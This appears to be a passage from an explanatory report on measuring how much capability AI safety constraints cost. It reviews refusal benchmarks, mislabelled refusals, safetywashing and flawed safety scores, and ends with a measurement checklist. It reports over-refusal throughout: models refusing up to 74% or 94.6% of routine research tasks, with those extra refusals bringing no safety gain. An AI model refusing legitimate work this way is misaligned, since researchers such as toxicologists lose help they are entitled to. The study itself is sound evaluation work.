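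Tests written by specialists have clearer labels. For *BioTIER* (2026), 15 experts with doctorates wrote 542 biology prompts, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of review and be approved by consensus. This probably removes many of the questions that experts disagree about, so the test is less informative about those.

Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, kept such questions. Their 61 routine tasks come from published research and include designing molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as in work on antivenoms. They tested 16 systems, which refused between 7% and 74% of attempts. The researchers do not treat every refusal as a mistake, since even an ideal agent might refuse some of the tasks, and they find no consensus on how much research is worth giving up for safety. The 74% refusal rate therefore measures strictness, and only part of it is wasted capability.

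The labels on the answers can also be wrong. *The Alignment Veto* rechecked 218,901 answers that an automated judge had counted as refusals and found that 36.5% probably were not. Correcting the labels lowered the average safety tax across 26 models from 7.3 to 6.2 points. Most of the change came from two models that tend to write long, evasive answers. The tax for one of them, FANAR-1.9B, fell from 20.5 points to 1.9.

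### Which prompts, and with what instructions?

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found that Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench but only 4.22% of those in XSTest. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% and 0.44%, so the gap between the models was about 10 percentage points on OR-Bench and 4 on XSTest. Llama's extra refusals did not make it safer than Qwen, since it gave harmful answers to 0.30% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, compared with 0.16% for Qwen. Across 21 open models, the over-refusal rate had almost no correlation with the rate of harmful answers.

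The standing instructions that accompany each prompt can matter even more. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) put the same 141 protein-design questions to 19 models and measured refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. They then tried different standing instructions with five models on 36 of the questions. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models, but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three. A refusal rate for one of those three models is hard to interpret without knowing which instructions were used.

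### Safety scores that track capability

To measure how much safety constraints reduce capability, researchers need a safety score that is not just another measure of capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether common safety tests meet this condition. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, the weighted sum that best captured the differences between the models. They calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking by capability. For every test in the table, a higher score means safer behaviour.

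| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common falsehoods | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | treating people equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | behaving ethically in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

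The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first three safety tests correlated more strongly with the capability score than many capability tests do with each other. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting general improvements of this kind as progress in safety.

A test of this kind can hide a loss. Suppose a developer releases a larger model with more safety training, and it gains 10 points on both TruthfulQA and mathematics. The safety training appears to have caused no loss, but the larger size may explain both gains, and the model might have gained 15 points in mathematics without the safety training. On a test like Sycophancy, where more capable models do worse, an ordinary improvement in capability can look like a trade-off with safety. A matched baseline avoids most of this problem because both versions of the model are the same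 size.

Scores on other safety tests are less correlated with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined agents are to act unsafely, found only a weak correlation between that inclination and users' rankings of the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models it tested and also among the most likely to act unsafely.

A safety score can also reward a model for becoming less capable. In the R-Judge test, models read records of agents' activity and label each as safe or unsafe. The test's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

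2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.690

Wang and colleagues found that flagging every record scored higher than five of the 21 models. If safety training made one of those five flag every record, its score would rise even though it could no longer tell the records apart.

### Starting from capability

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that researchers often choose training settings arbitrarily when they study how fine-tuning affects safety. Because developers in practice fine-tune a model to make it good at some task, Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing the settings that give the best accuracy on a task with checkable answers, and measuring safety and the coherence of the model's writing alongside it.

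Their experiments show why coherence matters. After training on multiple-choice science questions, some models answered safety questions with a single letter too. An automated judge marked many of these answers as unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone do harm. The judge mistook a lost ability to write proper answers for a loss of safety, and the measured rate of harmful answers from a small Qwen model rose from 27.0% to 48.7%.

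The tests also included SafeLoRA, which tries to preserve a model's safety by adjusting the changes that further training makes to its parameters. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on school mathematics.

| Training | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.46% | 6.93% |
| SafeLoRA, safest version | 49.73% | 2.50% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate version | 67.78% | 3.18% |

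Reporting the safest version would give a loss of 18.73 points, while reporting the most accurate one would give a loss of 0.68. The most accurate version gave harmful answers only slightly more often than the safest, so the larger loss is due more to the choice of version than to safety itself. On a set of harder science questions, however, SafeLoRA's most accurate version of the same Llama model was both less accurate and more harmful than the ordinarily trained one.

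The choice of safety test could also reverse the conclusion. After ordinary training on mathematics, the Llama model was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of harmful requests.

### Losses that tests miss

Benchmarks usually compare finished models, so they show the effect of a safety filter but not of a delayed release. Suppose a new model would save each user two hours a week, and safety work postpones its release by ten weeks. Each user loses 20 hours. If a filter then removes 5% of the model's benefit, each user loses another 0.1 hours a week. At that rate, the filter would take almost four years to match the loss from the delay.

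Tests that score each question separately also miss abandoned tasks. Weidener and colleagues point out that one refusal can stop an entire automated protein-design process, just as one blocked request could end a long session with Fable 5. In their own test, half of the 18 leading models often hedged but still gave some help with the riskiest questions. A simple count of refusals leaves out this partial help.

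The hardest loss to measure comes from requests that people don't make. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 requests a month, 500 of them from toxicologists. It refuses 40% of theirs and 0.1% of everyone else's, or 2.1% overall. If the toxicologists get tired of this and send only 100 requests the next month, the overall rate drops to 0.5%, although the chatbot is as strict as before and the toxicologists are worse off. Trip times also leave out people like the rider who used to avoid taking Waymos downtown.

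### Where the test's share can be estimated

We can estimate how much of the loss comes from the benchmarks mainly where someone has scored the same system in two ways. For example, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on Vals AI's science test by 37.62 points. In *The Alignment Veto*, wrong labels produced about 15% of the average safety tax and 91% of the tax for FANAR-1.9B. The choice of version accounts for nearly all of the 18.73-point loss with SafeLoRA.

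Some apparent gains also come from the test. R1-8B scored higher on AIME after SafeChain training, but the gain disappeared when other researchers averaged several attempts. Nearly all of the pessimistic agent's gain on the hopper robot's expert recordings came from a weak baseline.

It isn't possible to estimate how much of the reward that agents lost in CRAX comes from the benchmark, because nobody knows the best possible reward on those tasks or how much of the baseline's reward was worth having. The over-refusal rates in developers' system cards are just as hard to correct unless outsiders can see the prompts and answers.

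### A checklist for a fair measurement

1. Compare the system with a matched baseline that is equally well tuned, and state whether the baseline keeps the reward it earns by breaking the rule.
2. Report how much safety the constraint achieved next to how much capability it removed.
3. Test several budgets or refusal thresholds, and explain which one suits the intended use.
4. Include ordinary tasks as well as tasks that tempt the system to break the rule, and report them separately.
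5. Decide how to choose the final version of the model before looking at the test results.
6. Use enough questions to detect the smallest loss that would matter, repeat the runs, and publish the standard error.
7. Ask people who know the subject to label the prompts, and publish their disagreements.
8. Read a sample of the answers to find incoherent text, partial help and false refusals.
9. Publish the standing instructions, and state whether a blocked request counts as a failure or goes to a fallback model.
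10. Record delays and unfinished tasks, and ask former users why they left.
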